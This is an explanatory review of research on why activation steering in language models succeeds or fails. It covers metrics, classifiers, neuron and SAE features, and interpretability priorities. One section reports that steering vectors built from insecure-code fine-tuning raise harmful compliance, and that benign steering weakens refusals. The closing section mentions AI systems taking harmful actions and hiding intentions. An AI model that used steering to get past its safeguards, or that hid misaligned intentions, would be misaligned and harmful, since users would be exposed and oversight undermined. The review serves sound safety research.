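Most steering results are averages, so a gain can hide many inputs where steering did nothing or made things worse. If steering raises a behaviour score by 2 points on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30, the average still rises by 1.1 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many CAA vectors had the intended effect on average but little or the opposite effect on some inputs. For some behaviours, steering did not work at all.

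Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) write in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that this study and a 2025 study by Da Silva and colleagues dampened early optimism about steering. Success varied with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and it could fall when the inputs differed from the texts used to build the vector.

### Differences between concepts, prompts and models

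*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often steering fails. The study steered three small models towards 150 concepts on the same 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths. A language model classified each of the 1.4 million replies as under-steered if it lacked the concept, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, or successful if it contained the concept and answered coherently. The study excluded cases where the unsteered reply already contained the concept.

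They used two kinds of vector, the difference of means and the weights of a linear probe. The table gives the share of successful replies:

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Surface form | Way of responding | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| | Probe | 10.7% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
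| | Probe | 23.2% | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| | Probe | 18.4% | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

These rates cover every strength, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would give higher rates, and the differences between kinds of concept are more informative. The directions produced surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, about half as often as ways of responding, such as asking a clarifying question. This agrees with the earlier result that a difference of means can convey a broad trait but almost never an exact word.

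The best strength also depended on the concept. Some concepts had a wide range of usable coefficients, while for others a small increase took replies from under-steered to over-steered. The choice of prompt made less difference. A developer with a good coefficient for one concept can therefore try it on new prompts with some confidence, but shouldn't reuse it for another concept.

Coefficients carry over even less well between models. In Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors needed coefficients about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did. In Llama, probe vectors needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller than in the other two models. Much of this may be only a difference in units, but it still means that a setting can't be copied from one model to another.

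### Training pairs that disagree

A difference of means can fit the average contrastive pair but be wrong for an individual one. Suppose three pairs differ by 2, 2 and −1 along some line. The mean difference is 1, so adding the vector pushes the third text away from the behaviour the vector should promote.

The pairs can also agree on part of the direction and disagree on the rest. Differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the mean (3, 0), which points nearly the same way as both. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the mean (1, 0), which leaves out most of what either text needs. The average cosine between the pair differences *d<sub>i</sub>* and the steering vector *μ* measures this agreement:

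$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu\cdot d_i}{\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

It is 0.95 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, found that steering was more reliable where the pair differences agreed more closely with the vector. The thesis tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found this model easy to steer on some of these datasets and hard to steer on others.

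Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall, and their results were correlated across datasets. So if steering fails for a behaviour, rewording the prompts used to build the vector is unlikely to fix it.

### Weak separation between the two sides

Even when the pairs mostly agree, the two sides may overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared the distance between their means with the spread within each side:

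$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared distance between the means of the positive and negative activations by the sum of their variances over all dimensions. If the means are 2 apart and each side has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each side has a total variance of 4, the ratio falls to 0.5, although the vector is the same.

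They tested the ratio on six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their measure of steerability was the slope of the model's average preference for the target answer against the steering coefficient. Half of each dataset supplied the vector and the other half the test. The table shows the range of correlations across models, followed by the correlations for all models together once the researchers had removed differences between datasets or between layers:

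| Measure | Range across models | Datasets removed | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of pairs | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across the pooled data, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Part of this correlation may arise because a longer vector raises the ratio and, unless the researcher rescales it, also changes the activations more at the same coefficient. But the agreement between pairs predicts steerability almost as well and does not depend on the vector's length, so length can't explain the whole correlation.

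A developer can compute both measures from the training activations before generating any text, and use them to drop a weak dataset or choose a layer. Each measure gives one value for a whole dataset at one layer, so it cannot explain why steering works on one question and fails on the next.

There are two explanations for why poor separation goes with poor steering, and they suggest different remedies. Braun concludes that many behaviours are not linear in the model, so no single vector can represent them well. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a good direction may exist but be hard to recover from the data. They built artificial activations from a known direction plus noise from other features, then tried to recover the direction with CAA. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the recovered vector matched the true one. The match was only weakly related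 to the number of noise features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped.

The artificial data contained a linear direction by design, so the experiment cannot show that real behaviours have one, but it does show that poor separation isn't enough to conclude that a behaviour is non-linear. One could distinguish the explanations by computing the vector on each half of a large dataset. If the two vectors differ, more or cleaner pairs might help. If they agree and steering still fails, the problem is more likely to be the use of a single direction.

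### Several concepts in one vector

A vector may also combine several concepts, and different prompts may bring out different ones. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed a vector as the difference of means between biomedical questions and answers and general instructions. The vector made Qwen2.5-7B write about immune signalling in one reply, mouse models in another and a non-medical topic, the fuel consumption of heavy traffic, in a third.

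To split such a vector into parts, they matched each activation from the biomedical texts with the most similar activation from the general ones and subtracted the two. This removes much of what the token itself contributes and leaves the difference in context. They then trained an SAE with only 16 features on these differences, steered with each feature, and had a language model describe what changed. For one layer of Qwen, the features that passed a filter covered cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

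The researchers also had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies. The average similarity between those names shows how consistent a vector's effect is. The table compares the original vector with the average for its parts, on the biomedical data and on a second dataset of unsafe and safe replies:

| Model and layer | Biomedical: whole | Biomedical: parts | Unsafe replies: whole | Unsafe replies: parts |
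|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The parts were more consistent than the whole vector in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the whole vector represented almost entirely cyberattacks, so there was less to separate. The vectors for unsafe replies also contained components associated with refusing, which may be why steering with them often had little effect.

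Part of the improvement comes from the filter, which kept only directions with a clear and relevant meaning. When Hiramatsu and colleagues filtered randomly chosen pair differences in the same way, consistency also rose, though usually by less than with the SAE. Consistency also doesn't guarantee success. A direction that predictably adds talk of cell signalling to every reply may be useless to someone who wanted medical advice in plain language.

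The method could also help with bias audits, where a race vector may also encode formality. Splitting the vector into these parts and repeating the audit with each would show which one changes the model's decision.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

For some concepts, no fixed vector can work on every input. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday moves Friday almost directly towards Thursday (with a cosine of 0.90), because the days run the opposite way on that side of the circle. Averaging all seven one-day steps doesn't help, because they add up to zero.

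There is little evidence that this causes the failures researchers see with personality or safety, though it would explain reversed effects. If it did cause them, behaviours whose pair differences spread over more dimensions should be harder to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai estimated this intrinsic dimension and found that behaviours with more dimensions were slightly easier to steer, but the correlation was weak and nearly vanished once they accounted for layers. On the persona datasets alone, behaviours with more dimensions were harder to steer, as expected.

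Intrinsic dimension may also be a poor test, because differences between texts vary in many ways unrelated to the target behaviour, and all of them add to it. A better test would check whether several local vectors, each computed from a group of similar inputs, succeed where a single vector fails.

### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

Since no measure of the training data can tell one input from another, Fan and colleagues looked for signs of failure in the reply itself. Their method, SteerBoost, lets the steered model write up to six tokens, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering. Any difference in the activations must come from the vector. With *h̃* for the steered activation, *h* for the unsteered one and *v* for the vector, the most useful measurements were

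$$\cos(\tilde h,\,v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(\tilde h-h,\,v)$$

The first measures how closely the activation points along *v*, and the second measures how much of the change caused by adding *v* still points along it in later layers. The change points exactly along *v* at first, but later layers can alter its direction. The size of the change was less informative than its direction.

A classifier uses these measurements, taken at several layers and tokens, to predict whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Fan and colleagues scored it with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, weights the three outcomes equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 on concepts absent from training. For probe vectors, it scored 0.68 to 0.74 on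 familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on absent ones. More than three quarters of the classifier's predictive information for difference-of-means vectors came from the first two tokens.

The classifier caught 87 to 93% of over-steered replies and 68 to 77% of under-steered ones. It was worst at recognising successful replies, mistaking 20 to 37% of them for under-steered ones. A user can therefore stop the reply and lower the coefficient when the classifier predicts over-steering. Raising the coefficient when it predicts under-steering is riskier, because the reply might have succeeded without the change.

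The predictions can also speed up the search for a strength that works. For each prompt, Fan and colleagues ranked all the strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full replies for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. This method found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every one, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as raising the strength until a reply succeeded. Another model still had to judge the finished replies.

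All three models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and training the classifier took a large collection of labelled replies. For someone with a single vector and a few prompts, trying several strengths would be easier. The method is more useful for a service that steers many concepts, especially as it also works on some concepts absent from its training data.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

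A direction can also affect inputs it was not meant to affect. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect without changing the weights.

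They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then gave the copy and the original the same coding requests without the answers. The vector at each layer was the average difference between their activations:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(x_i)\big)$$

The researchers added three times this vector to the original model at a few layers, while it read the prompt and wrote its first tokens. They then tested it on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and counted replies that were both harmful and coherent:

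| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
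| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering raised the rate of harmful replies in every model. In the main control, a vector made from secure code by the same procedure in Qwen3.5-27B produced no harmful replies on either test. All but one of the 613 replies were coherent, so incoherent text does not explain the result. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports raised the rate in the same model, as the insecure code vector had.

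The control is good but incomplete evidence that the content of the fine-tuning data matters. The researchers did not scale the vectors to equal length, so the secure-code vector may have changed the activations less. The model fine-tuned on secure code also gave harmful replies to 9.9% and 15.0% of the requests, so a vector doesn't simply reproduce the behaviour of the model it came from. Testing a random vector of matched strength would also have been useful, because Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors weakened refusals.

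The paper concludes that steering causes worse misalignment than fine-tuning. However, steering at three times the average difference shifts those layers more on average than fine-tuning did. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B at other layers, a strength of 1 produced one harmful reply in 313, and a strength of 2.5 produced 117. A strength of 5 produced none, because almost every reply was incoherent. The rates are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appear to be identical settings on StrongREJECT. That gap is larger than the one between steering and fine-tuning in that model.

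"Misalignment" here means complying with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models could refuse such requests and still behave badly in open conversation, so the steered models may have a different problem, closer to a general loss of refusals. A developer who steers towards a formal style would not use a vector from insecure code, so a 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues is more relevant to them. It found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as answering in a fixed data format, made it easier to get past a model's safeguards. Testing refusals with the steering switched on would detect both problems.

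### Neurons or SAE features

Mixed directions raise the question of which parts of a model to use as knobs. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this impression was mistaken.

A neuron here is a unit in a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. It computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Like an SAE feature, a neuron has its own direction, but finding that direction doesn't require training a second network.

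Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons which seem to mix concepts have mostly grown from one concept into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. The estimate, which Cammarata calls preliminary, depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

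A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated meanings.

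*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

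A neuron can work as a knob, with one clear effect on the output, even if the texts that activate it have no clear pattern. Judging it by those texts would repeat the mistake of choosing SAE features by how often they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

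Critics doubt that these results make whole models easy to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, again allowing error to rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but far more of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

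Because so many neurons are active, a single neuron is unlikely to control a trait as broad as extraversion. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A knob made from neurons would therefore probably need a group of them, just as steering often improves when researchers combine several SAE features.

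Neurons avoid one weakness of SAEs, which leave part of every activation unexplained, but which works better for a particular knob has to be tested. The fairest comparison would choose neurons and SAE features by their effect on the output, set their strengths using the same data, and measure how often each changes the answer on new prompts.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a whole model in terms of its components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team mainly works on detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but it also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

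Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude and other systems have also taken harmful actions that someone has to investigate. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

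These priorities favour tools that work without a complete list of neurons or SAE features, though they do not settle which of the two make better knobs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, made by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions could reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model being studied had inferred from context. An auditor could use them to find applications in which a model has guessed the applicant's gender, then steer the model on those applications to see whether the guess affects its decision.
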